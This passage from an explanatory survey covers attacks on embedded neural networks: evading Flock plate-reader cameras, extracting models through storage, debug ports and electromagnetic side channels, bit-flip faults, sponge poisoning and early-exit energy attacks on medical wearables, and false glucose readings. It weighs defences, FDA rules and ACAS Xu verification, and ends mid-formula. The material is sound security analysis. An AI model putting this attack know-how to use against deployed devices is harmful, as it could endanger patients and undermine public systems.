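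Swearingen left the number plate uncovered because obscuring it is illegal. Cluley says it "remains to be seen" whether a printed pattern on the bodywork could itself become an offence. If the camera triggered on anything that looks like a plate, as well as on the shape of a vehicle, a driver would have to tamper with the plate illegally to escape. This defence would cause more false triggers, since Flock's plate detector already mistakes some bumper stickers for plates.

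### Police searches and privacy

More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock's technology, according to company figures cited in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). The advocacy group DeFlock counts more than 130,000 AI plate readers of all makes on American streets. Police leaders say the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people, and a preliminary study suggests they deter car theft.

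The same records show where any driver has been. Anderson reports that some officers have used them to stalk former partners, and that a Texas sheriff's office tracked a woman who may have had an abortion. Swearingen says he began his project after feeling uneasy about being tracked at a protest, and he describes the patterns as a way to "opt out of being tracked". This is a serious motive, but a wrap that hides a car from an abusive officer would hide it equally well from a search for a kidnapped child.

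Critics also point to errors. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department, which found misread plates in 71% of the alerts it received. Jalopnik, probably describing the same result, reports that cameras in Roseville read plates correctly only 29% of the time, which is a different and much worse claim. An alert occurs only when a reading matches a listed plate, so most alerts can be wrong even if few readings are. Suppose 100,000 cars pass, and the camera correctly identifies 10 wanted ones but misreads 25 others as listed plates. Then 71% of the alerts are wrong, although only 0.025% of the cars caused a false one. Even at that low rate, a false match can lead police to stop a driver at gunpoint.

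Flock responded to the wider criticism in August by recommending shorter storage periods and cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system. According to DeFlock, at least 100 cities have switched off plate readers or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. A bill announced in September would use federal highway funding to push states to restrict the cameras. Any of these measures would protect far more drivers than a car wrap.

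### The contents of a stolen camera

In September, a group called stegan0gram tore down a Flock camera above a road and made a near-complete copy of its data, according to Cox (2026) in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*. The group shared the files with journalists and said it was also publishing its method so that others could repeat it.

Flock had said that on-device encryption protected its cameras. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the hackers got into the camera's Android system and found several unencrypted storage areas. One held the key to another area that contained much of the camera's video and many of its photographs. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted.

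TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the clips lasted one to two seconds each, and that separate logs covering about 21 days recorded roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. The camera selected and cropped useful frames and sent them over a mobile connection to Flock's servers, which apparently read the plates. The detector on the camera is therefore critical, because if it misses a car, the more powerful software on the servers never receives the picture.

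The logs also contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save images when the storage was full, along with crashes and reboots. These were availability failures, and the reports do not attribute them to an attacker.

Flock replied that removing and tampering with its cameras is illegal, that it had received no report through its disclosure process, and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. A year earlier, the security researcher Jon Gaines had documented flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Flock reader. Flock said then that an attacker would need physical access, and that images stayed on the device only briefly after upload. The recovered footage appears to contradict the claim about images. The claim about physical access is correct but not very reassuring for equipment on public poles, since people have vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 states and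 stolen some.

### Four attackers and one fleet

The group behind the teardown had a different kind of access from the driver of a patterned car. Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, separate such cases with four attacker profiles:

| Profile | What the attacker can do | Nearest example from Flock cameras |
|---|---|---|
| A1, input and query access | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device normally exposes | The driver of a patterned car, who may see no output at all |
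| A2, software control | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the protected part of the device | Someone using the flaws that Gaines documented, once inside |
| A3, device capture | Read storage, use debug interfaces, measure power or electromagnetic emissions, and induce some faults | stegan0gram |
| A4, laboratory access | Also open the chip's package and probe its circuits | None reported |

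The profiles are only roughly in order of the access they need. Software alone can trigger some hardware faults, so an A2 attacker may have abilities similar to an A3 attacker's. Someone holding a device also does not automatically control its protected part. Oesch and colleagues also want every security claim to state the attacker's budget, including the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices.

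That last number matters because every unit in a fleet may run the same model. Suppose each camera has a one in 10,000 chance per year of falling into the hands of someone able to extract its model. With $N$ cameras and a chance $q$ for each, the chance of at least one extraction is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^N$$

This gives 63% for 10,000 cameras and more than 99% for 50,000. A risk that looks negligible for one camera is therefore nearly certain for a large fleet.

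### Copying the model

Reading the storage is the most direct way to copy a model. If the weights are unencrypted, or the key is stored beside them, an attacker can copy them without knowing anything about machine learning. A debug port, which engineers use to inspect a chip during development, can provide the same access if the manufacturer leaves it open. *Enhancing TinyML Security* (Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack through an inadequately protected debug port as the most obvious hardware attack, but notes that hardware attacks generally take skill and can be expensive. An attacker may also disturb the power supply at the right moment to make a chip skip a protection. Any of these methods can produce an exact copy of the model, which allows white-box attacks.

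Even if the storage is well protected, the running chip can leak information through its power use and electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker who knows the inputs can compare many measurements with the pattern that each possible weight would produce. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the search is feasible if the attacker can test weights one at a time instead of guessing them all together. BarraCUDA, an attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards, recovers network weights from electromagnetic measurements. Several of the tracker tests also used Jetson boards.

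The main effort goes into reducing noise. Averaging $n$ measurements of the same computation reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the useful signal is a twentieth of the noise, averaging 10,000 measurements makes it five times as large as the remaining noise. A device that processes 30 frames per second would produce that many in under six minutes. However, a full attack has to separate many weights and needs a probe close to the right part of the chip.

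The least invasive method is to train a substitute model on the device's outputs. Huckelberry and colleagues needed at most a few hours of access to do this. Shah and colleagues point out that the substitute's quality depends on the data the attacker collects and on how well the training reproduces the original. A passer-by cannot collect this data from a roadside camera, because the camera does not display its detections, but someone who has a unit and can read its output can.

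### Transfer between versions of a model

An attacker often computes an adversarial example on a full-precision model, while the device runs a quantized version. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested how well such examples carry over to networks small enough for microcontrollers. It covered three image tasks (recognizing everyday objects, detecting whether a person is present, and identifying coffee plant diseases), ten attacks, and 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of each network.

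The attacks transferred poorly to the quantized networks, though they affected the 16-bit versions more than the 8-bit ones. Rounding explains part of this. If a network rounds values to whole steps and an attack adds 0.3 steps, a value of 10.1 becomes 10.4 and still rounds to 10, so the change disappears. A value of 10.4 becomes 10.7 and rounds to 11, so the change more than triples. About 30% of values move by a full step and the rest stay the same, which preserves the average change but leaves the attacker with less control over where it occurs. A 16-bit format has 256 times as many steps as an 8-bit one over the same range, so it preserves much more of the original attack.

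Costa and Pinto found that quantization reduces the effect of small disturbances but can amplify larger ones. Quantization may therefore be a poor defense against printed patterns, which change the image heavily. This is an inference from their results, since they tested only digital attacks.

Shah and colleagues built attacks on a powerful host computer and then ran the models on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small computer with 1 GB of memory, and an ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 KB. The attacks transferred to both devices, a less comforting result than that of Huckelberry and colleagues. The two studies used different models and attacks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The task also matters, as Huckelberry and colleagues' results varied widely between photograph classification and person detection.

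For a fleet, the average transfer rate may matter less than these studies suggest, because someone with a captured unit can test each candidate pattern on the deployed version before using it elsewhere. At a 20% transfer rate, a single untested pattern would fail on most devices, but an attacker who can test patterns first would still have one in five that works.

Small devices can also use some defences. Among the six that Costa and Pinto tested, cleaning up the input worked very well against small changes but was inadequate against larger ones. Training on adversarial examples gave less protection against small changes, but it still helped after quantization and adds no computation on the device. Training is probably the better starting point for a manufacturer worried about printed patterns.

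### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker may be able to change the model itself by flipping bits in memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Bits occasionally flip by accident, and an attacker can sometimes flip them by disturbing the hardware. Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that caused faults through software by misusing a processor's power controls, without opening the device.

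The damage depends on which bit changes and how the device stores its weights:

| Format | Flipped bit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | lowest | 5 | 4 |
| 8-bit integer | highest | 5 | −123 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest | 0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | highest exponent bit | 0.5 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Quantization helps because an 8-bit weight stays within a small range even after a bit flip, while a single flip can make a floating-point weight large enough to outweigh all the others in the network. A flip that changes an 8-bit weight from 5 to −123 can still do harm if many outputs depend on that weight.

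A bit flip in the weights can slow the stages after the network but not a plain network itself, which performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are. If the changed weight raises the scores of candidate boxes, more of them pass the threshold and reach non-maximum suppression. A projected pattern has the same effect only while it is in the camera's view, whereas a flipped bit affects every frame until the device reloads its weights. A work budget limits the damage in both cases.

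Bit-flip attacks are harder to scale across a fleet than adversarial examples. An attacker could study one captured unit to learn which weights matter most in every unit, but would still have to cause the fault in each target. A device can also check for flips by periodically recomputing a checksum of the loaded weights.

### Signed boot, isolated execution and attestation

Signed boot makes a chip check the manufacturer's digital signature before it runs any software. If the check also covers the model and its updates, someone who captures a camera cannot install a modified network and put the camera back. Rollback prevention refuses old versions that carry a valid signature but have known flaws. Neither measure keeps anything secret, so signed boot alone would not have stopped stegan0gram from copying the storage. Signed boot also accepts a malicious model that was signed by mistake or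 with a stolen key. Because it checks the weights when the device starts, it does not detect a bit that flips in memory later.

Isolated execution runs sensitive code in a protected area that the rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read or change. It is mainly a defence against A2 attackers, and it can keep keys and weights out of reach of a compromised application. On small devices, the protected area usually has too little memory for a whole network, so designers have to choose which parts to put in it. One design, DarkneTZ, protects only selected layers. The work on another design, TEESlice, showed that this can give little protection if the exposed layers come from a public model the attacker already has. A third design, Slalom, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator and checks the results, but this still exposes the weights to the accelerator.

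Isolation also does not stop physical effects. CLKSCREW and Plundervolt both broke protected areas on commercial processors, and electromagnetic emissions pass through a boundary that exists only in the chip's logic. Masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts, makes the emissions less informative. Oesch and colleagues cite an overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times in circuit area and delay combined for masked neural networks, which is too much for most embedded products. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of microcontrollers that also found masking infeasible, but found signed boot and protection against reading the memory practical.

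A cheaper idea is to keep changing the stored weights without changing what the network computes. If a neuron's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the next layer receives the same result, provided the neuron only replaces negative values with zero. The device can also reorder the neurons. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, followed by a layer with weights $V$, the new values are

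$$W' = DPW, \qquad b' = DPb, \qquad V' = VP^{\mathsf T}D^{-1}$$

where $P$ reorders the neurons and $D$ multiplies each by a positive number. Doing this at every start would make it harder to average measurements across restarts. It gives no protection against adversarial examples, because the network's answers stay the same, and rounding can break the exact equality in a quantized network. Oesch and colleagues present it as an open research question.

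Attestation lets a device prove to a server which software it is running. The server can withhold the model, or the key that decrypts it, until the device shows it is in an approved state. This would avoid leaving a permanent key in unencrypted storage. Attestation suits a camera with a mobile connection better than a drone that has to start without one. The proof must come from protected hardware, because a compromised application can report the expected value. Even a sound proof covers only the moment it was made, so it doesn't establish that the device used the approved model for a later picture.

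Manufacturers can partly close that gap by sending devices test pictures with known answers. The test would catch a badly corrupted network, and timing the responses could also reveal a slowdown. But a compromised device may recognise the test pictures and answer only those correctly.

None of the three protections makes the model harder to fool. Oesch and colleagues stress that an adversarial image can still fool a model whose weights are perfectly protected. Research has put more effort into theft. About half of the defence papers reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues address it, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Preventing theft forces an attacker back to black-box methods, but those were apparently enough for the driver of the patterned Yaris.

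### Different models on different devices

If attackers are likely to extract a model from some device in a large fleet, the manufacturer can try to limit how useful that model is to them. One approach is per-device diversity, which gives devices different models, for example by varying the training data, starting values or architecture. Adversarial examples often transfer between independently trained models, so models with different weights may still share weaknesses.

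A simple model shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose the manufacturer spreads $m$ versions evenly over a fleet and an attacker captures $c$ random units. The expected share of the fleet whose version the attacker now has is

$$E = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^c$$

If a pattern works with probability $s$ on a captured version and $t$ on any other, its chance against a random unit is $sE + t(1-E)$. With ten versions and $s$ = 90%, the results are:

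| Captured units | Transfer rate 5% | Transfer rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 80% | 84% |

With one shared model, a single capture would give 90%. Diversity helps a great deal against an attacker with one stolen camera if transfer is low, but much less against an organised group that collects twenty. The calculation assumes one pattern can work equally well on all captured versions, which favours the attacker. It also keeps the transfer rate fixed, although a pattern built on several models may well transfer better to one the attacker hasn't captured.

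Oesch and colleagues propose testing fleets in roughly this way, by attacking unseen devices and reporting success against the number of units captured. Earlier methods trained diverse networks to work as a group, and it is still unknown whether they protect a fleet in which each device runs only one network. A manufacturer would also have to train, test and update every version, which is a heavy burden when each release needs its own safety evidence. Using different models does not help if all units share a password or a software flaw.

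After a theft, the manufacturer can revoke the stolen unit's credentials and cut off its updates, but it cannot recall the weights. The manufacturer can also quarantine units that behave suspiciously. A plate reader quarantined by mistake misses some photographs, but Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. They also warn that an attacker able to trigger a device's tamper alarm could use it to shut the device down.

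## Wearable and implanted medical devices

A heart monitor or insulin pump serves one person, so an attacker usually has to reach that person, their phone or the radio link between the phone and the device. A false reading can lead to the wrong treatment, and a drained battery can stop treatment or monitoring. Replacing an implant's battery takes surgery.

### Altered heart traces

Many watches and handheld monitors record a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and a neural network checks it for an irregular rhythm. In 2020, Han and colleagues published an attack on such a network in *Nature Medicine*. The usual gradient attack changes each point of the signal separately, which leaves small square steps that do not occur in real ECGs. Han and colleagues smoothed the changes so that specialists could not see them. The network then misclassified 74% of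 the traces it had previously classified correctly.

They tested stored recordings, not a monitor on a patient. Their attacker has to change the recording after the sensor captures it, for example in a phone app or in a file on its way to a clinic. This is most plausible when somebody benefits from a false diagnosis, which Han and colleagues specifically warned about. However, *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* reports that clinics often keep ECGs on paper or as PDF files in many different layouts. Printing and scanning could erase very small changes before the recording reaches the doctor.

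Altering a live signal is harder, because the attacker cannot compute a change for a heartbeat that has not happened yet. The attacker could instead use a universal perturbation, which *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes as a pattern that can fool a network when added to any input. It is unclear whether such a pattern would still work amid the noise from muscles and loose electrodes.

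The same paper proposes a defence that combines several networks trained to rely on different features, so a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others. On a small monitor, three networks of equal size would use about three times as much energy as one, a larger increase than most of the battery attacks described below cause.

### False glucose readings

An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a program that chooses the dose and a pump that delivers it. The program may use a neural network to predict the patient's glucose level. *GlucOS* (2024), a design for a more secure system of this kind, identifies low blood glucose as the most serious health risk. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, and nobody can remove the insulin once the pump has delivered it.

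A false high reading is therefore more dangerous than a false low one. A simple dose calculator divides the excess glucose by the amount that one unit of insulin removes:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{k}$$

Suppose a patient's glucose is at its target of 110 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL, and the dosing program receives a false reading of 181 mg/dL. The program chooses 1.4 units, which would lower the patient's glucose to about 40 mg/dL. Doctors consider anything below 54 mg/dL serious.

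*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy et al., 2024) describes an attack that exploits a known weakness in the Bluetooth link between a glucose meter and a phone app. The attacker raises normal or low readings above 125 mg/dL if the patient is fasting, or above 180 mg/dL after a meal, so that a prediction model forecasts high glucose. A software tool searched for changes that still produced a valid record. The study also identified three diabetes products as vulnerable to attacks of this type, but it measured the effect on the prediction model, not on a pump or a patient.

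*Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) extends the case and again simulates the attack, using recorded data from people with type 1 diabetes. In this system, the app calculates a dose and the patient must approve it before the pump delivers it. Patients who feel their glucose dropping might refuse the dose, but many would check the app first, and the app would show the false value. The paper proposes training an anomaly detector on data from the patients least vulnerable to the attack.

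An attacker who can send any glucose reading over the radio link hardly needs an adversarial example, since a conventional dose calculator would also respond to a false reading. Encrypting the link and verifying the sender's identity would stop both ordinary false readings and adversarial ones sent this way. A neural network makes the problem worse mainly if it overreacts to small, plausible changes in the readings that an anomaly detector would accept.

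*GlucOS* describes a hypothetical attack that a secure link cannot stop. Someone who prepares the patient's food, for instance in a restaurant, could choose the amount of carbohydrate so that the resulting glucose readings mislead the model, even though the readings are accurate and the sensor and pump work correctly. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of both the patient and the model.

| Work | Where the attacker is | Evidence |
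|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Between the sensor and the ECG classifier | Stored recordings |
| *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks* | On the radio link between meter and phone | Tests on a prediction model |
| *Learning from the Good Ones* | At the readings that enter the prediction model | Simulation with patient data |
| *GlucOS* | In the kitchen | Threat scenario |

A limit on the dose helps in all three glucose cases, whatever made the prediction wrong. In the example above, with a maximum of 0.5 units, the patient's glucose would fall to 85 mg/dL instead of 39. The limit also has to cover the total over several hours, because a program that repeats a small dose every five minutes soon reaches a dangerous amount. With a strict limit, however, a patient whose glucose really is high will have to wait longer for it to fall.

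### How chips save energy by skipping zeros

A neural network multiplies the outputs of one layer, called activations, by the weights of the next. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative activation with zero. These zeros add nothing to the result, so a suitable chip can skip multiplying them and often skip the associated memory access.

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier measurements in which an average of 44% of a network's operations involved a zero. An accelerator designed to skip these operations halved the energy use of several networks. Ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, as Gu and colleagues note in their survey, so they have no such saving for an attacker to remove.

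Zeros can also occur in the weights. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) cite a Samsung phone chip that performs 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt on a network with no zero weights, and 11.5 trillion when 75% of the weights are zero. They take this as a sign that phones are open to the same attacks as larger accelerators. The chip's figures are weak evidence for attacks through the input, because an input can change the activations but not the weights, though an attacker who controls the training can change both.

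### Sponge examples

In the 2020 work that introduced them, sponge examples had their largest effects on language models. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacks often raised energy use and latency about 30-fold, and one raised a cloud translator's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the increase came from longer text that the models had to process and generate. A network that classifies two seconds of movement data always receives the same amount of data and gives one answer, so an attacker can raise its energy use or latency only by reducing the number of zeros in its calculations.

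On image classifiers, which also have inputs of fixed size, the 2020 attacks raised energy use by only 1% to 3% over ordinary photographs. These figures come from a simulated accelerator because the differences were too small to measure reliably on a graphics processor. With ordinary photographs and the common network ResNet-18, the accelerator already used about 87% of the energy of a chip that does not skip zeros, so even an input that removed every zero would raise energy use by only about 15%.

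Later accounts of these results differ. Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) also give the 3% maximum in *The SkipSponge Attack*, but add that they could not reproduce the original results and that the complete code was not public. Gu and colleagues attribute the 3% to this later paper, but it comes from the original. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) reimplemented both image attacks and obtained average shares of nonzero activations within about four percentage points of the original values. They did not measure energy, so their result supports the mechanism but does not settle how much energy the attacks use.

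Müller and Quiring also explained why the attacks work. The optimised images consisted mostly of evenly coloured surfaces. A network's filters respond to patterns, so on an even surface all their outputs are close to zero. The next step, batch normalization, rescales these outputs and often shifts them slightly upwards. The following example uses a shift of 0.3 and leaves out the rescaling:

| | Textured image | Evenly coloured image |
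|---|---|---|
| Filter outputs | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| After the shift | −1.7, −0.7, 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Still nonzero after ReLU | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On ResNet-18, ordinary photographs left 59% of the activations nonzero, and the two original attacks raised this to about 67%. Nearly uniform images with a little random noise reached 71% without any optimisation. The 100 most suitable ordinary photographs reached 68%, so a photograph of a blank wall might work about as well as an optimised image.

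The effect can be larger on spiking neural networks, which some designers favour for low-power sensors because their neurons compute only when they receive a pulse. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Raptis and Stratigopoulos increased the number of these computations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 with changes computed for each input, while at least 98% of predictions stayed the same. A single fixed pattern for all inputs increased the number by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24 and changed between 9% and 27% of predictions. They estimated energy from the number of operations rather than measuring it on a chip.

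An attacker also has to keep feeding sponge examples to the device. For a heart monitor, this requires control of the signal or the software that handles it, and an attacker with that much control could do more harm by falsifying readings.

### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning changes the network itself, so that ordinary inputs use more energy. Cinà and colleagues consider a company that pays someone else to train a network and checks the accuracy of the result. The attacker trains the network with a modified objective:

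$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

The first sum is the normal training error over the dataset $D$. The second rewards nonzero activations on a subset $P$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. A count of nonzero activations has no useful gradient, so each activation $\phi$ instead contributes $\phi^2/(\phi^2+\sigma)$ to $E$. With $\sigma$ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes nothing and one of 0.1 contributes 0.99. The attacker can therefore get a high value of $E$ from many small activations that hardly affect the network's answers.

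In simulation, this raised energy use by up to 57% while accuracy stayed within three percentage points, according to Gu and colleagues. Te Lintelo and colleagues compared sponge poisoning with their own attack, SkipSponge, which needs only a finished network and less than 1% of the training data. It raises the constants that a network adds just before ReLU, one at a time, and stops when accuracy has dropped by about five points. Both attacks ran on the same kind of simulated accelerator:

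| Network and task | Normal accuracy | Sponge poisoning: accuracy | Sponge poisoning: extra energy | SkipSponge: accuracy | SkipSponge: extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, handwritten digits | 99% | 97% | 8.9% | 94% | 11.8% |
| VGG-16, road signs | 88% | 74% | 25.8% | 83% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-18, handwritten digits | 99% | 98% | 6.4% | 94% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-18, road signs | 93% | 92% | 13.6% | 88% | 3.6% |

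A buyer would probably notice a drop from 88% to 74%, but not one from 93% to 92%. Sponge poisoning is easier to detect from the activations than SkipSponge, because it can make more than 99% of them positive. SkipSponge changes only some layers, sometimes by just a few percentage points. Manufacturers can also measure a delivered network's energy use on the real chip. An attacker who knows the permitted maximum can stay just below it, as Cinà and colleagues note, but the designers have allowed for that much energy use.

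Wang and colleagues tested the attack on real phones, using small networks designed for mobile devices. They found that newer processors with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones without them, because the newer processors save more energy and the attack can undo those savings.

Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, applied sponge poisoning to networks that recognise activities such as walking from motion-sensor data. As a defence, they tested pruning, which removes the least important weights or neurons. Pruning 10% of the neurons clearly reduced energy use and delay while keeping accuracy similar, and pruning weights generally worked better than pruning neurons. Gu and colleagues write that energy overhead fell from about 4 times to 1.3 times, although Hasan and colleagues do not state these factors in their text.

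There are good reasons to doubt the fourfold increase. Hasan and colleagues ran the networks on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not on a wearable, and such cards generally do not skip scattered zeros. Some of their energy readings were zero because they fell below the measuring tool's precision. Pruning also reduced the energy used by the unpoisoned networks, so part of the improvement is unrelated to the attack. Pruning may well be a useful defence, but determining how useful would require a test on a real sensor chip.

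### Early exits

Some networks save energy by stopping early. They have additional outputs along the way, and if one of these is confident enough, the device accepts its answer and skips the remaining layers. Suppose the first exit needs 20% of the full computation and 80% of inputs leave there, while the rest run to the end. The average cost is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.36$$

of the full computation. An attacker who keeps the network's confidence low at the first exit can force every input to the end, which raises the average cost by a factor of 2.8.

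DeepSloth, an attack in the survey by Gu and colleagues, removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. When the attacker had access to the weights, the attack also reduced accuracy by 75% to 99%, which a user would soon notice. In a test with a network split between a small device and a cloud server, at least 96% of inputs continued to the server. On a wearable that passes difficult cases to a phone, DeepSloth would also use energy for radio transmission. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also list attacks that disable early exits by poisoning the training.

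EREBA attacks networks that adapt their computation to the input, and it works without access to their weights. It raised energy use by up to 2,000%, which is possible only if the ordinary input used less than 5% of the network's maximum energy. The networks that save the most energy on average can therefore have the largest relative increase under attack.

The full network still sets an upper limit on energy use, and a manufacturer can choose a battery that supports it. A cheaper solution is to cap the number of full runs per hour. But a patient with a rare heart rhythm may also produce many uncertain results, and a device that had reached the cap would then use the early answer when the full analysis mattered most.

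### From inference energy to battery life

The formula for how much one slow stage delays a whole pipeline also works for energy. If the network accounts for a share $s$ of a device's total energy use and an attack multiplies that part by $A$, the battery life falls from $T$ to

$$T' = \frac{T}{1+s(A-1)}$$

The table applies this to three hypothetical devices. The watch has a 1,200 milliwatt-hour battery and uses an average of 40 milliwatts, including 2 for the network. The sensor patch uses 1 milliwatt, including 0.6 for the network, and its battery lasts 28 days. The implant lasts ten years and uses 5% of its energy for the network. The attack is assumed to continue for the whole life of the battery.

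| Energy used by the network | Watch | Sensor patch | Implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30.0 hours | 28.0 days | 10.0 years |
| 1.03 times | 30.0 hours | 27.5 days | 10.0 years |
| 1.3 times | 29.6 hours | 23.7 days | 9.9 years |
| 1.57 times | 29.2 hours | 20.9 days | 9.7 years |
| 4 times | 26.1 hours | 10.0 days | 8.7 years |

A fourfold increase in the network's energy use shortens the watch's battery life by about four hours, which its owner may not notice, but it drains the patch's battery in 10 days instead of 28. To halve the battery life, an attacker would have to multiply the network's energy use by 21 on the watch, but by only 2.7 on the patch. A fourfold increase that lasts one day shortens the implant's ten-year battery life by less than four hours, so poisoned training is a greater concern for implants than a sponge example.

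False alarms may drain a battery faster than a sponge attack. If the patch needs 60 millijoules to send an alert and a short recording to a phone, one false alert per minute adds 1 milliwatt to the patch's average power draw and halves its battery life to 14 days. An attacker could cause these alerts with an ordinary integrity attack.

An attacker can drain an implant's battery without exploiting machine learning. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that weaknesses in certain Abbott pacemakers could let someone nearby use radio to drain the battery quickly or change the pacing. The weaknesses affected about 465,000 devices in the United States, and patients had to visit a clinic for the firmware update. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack.

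### US requirements for manufacturers

Since 2023, US law has set cybersecurity requirements for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Under the FDA's interpretation, a device with only a Bluetooth connection can qualify. Manufacturers must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale, provide security updates, and list the device's software components. They must also show that their development process gives reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

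The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in June 2025, describes the evidence the agency expects from manufacturers. It recommends a threat model covering the whole system, including phones, servers and update channels. It also recommends that manufacturers assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness rather than how often this has happened, and that they analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once, which is relevant when thousands of devices run the same neural network. The recommended tests include sending malformed inputs and trying to break into the system. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that does not follow it needs another way to meet the legal requirements.

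These recommendations clearly cover the false Bluetooth readings in the glucose case, since the FDA expects secure communication. They also cover battery-draining attacks in principle, because availability is one of the FDA's security objectives. They cover adversarial examples only indirectly, through the threat model. The guidance doesn't require a test for adversarial examples, set a maximum success rate for such attacks, or limit how much extra energy an input may make the device use.

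The FDA addressed the subject more directly in January 2025, in draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The draft lists poisoned training data and inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats manufacturers should consider, but it does not specify how well a model must withstand them. A manufacturer could therefore describe these threats and its protections against them without reporting how the model performs under a strong attack.

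Repairing a vulnerable network can also take longer than fixing ordinary software, because retraining may change how the device performs on patients, and a significant change normally needs a new FDA review. Manufacturers can avoid that review if the FDA has already approved a plan that specifies the change and how it will be tested. A plan that covers retraining against newly discovered attacks would allow a faster response, but the manufacturer would have to prepare it before the device goes on sale.

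## Aircraft collision avoidance and proofs about networks

Even many failed attacks are limited evidence that a network is safe, because a new attack may succeed. A proof that no input in a stated range can cause a particular wrong output would be much stronger evidence. A standard test case for such proofs is a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

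### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. Its designers scored the possible manoeuvres in a huge number of encounters and stored the scores in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes, to approximate the scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation and took about as long to run.

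Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle $\theta$ at which the intruder appears, measured from the drone's own heading
- the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed $v_{\text{own}}$
- the intruder's speed $v_{\text{int}}$
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
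- the previous advice

The researchers chose nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. It has six hidden layers with 300 units in total, and about 13,000 parameters, far fewer than most image networks. It outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

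Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but a network also produces outputs for every point between them. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault at an untested point. An attacker could also exploit such a fault. The pilot of another aircraft controls or influences four of the five inputs, and could create an adversarial example by flying to the right place at the right speed.

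A designer can also compress the table without a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a graph of yes-or-no decisions and compares it with the networks and the original table on embedded computers.

### A property in words and as a formula

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In this situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". They defined the situation as a region $R$ of inputs, in feet, radians and feet per second:

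$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

If $s_a(x)$ is the score for advice $a$ at input $x$, and COC stands for "clear of conflict", the property is

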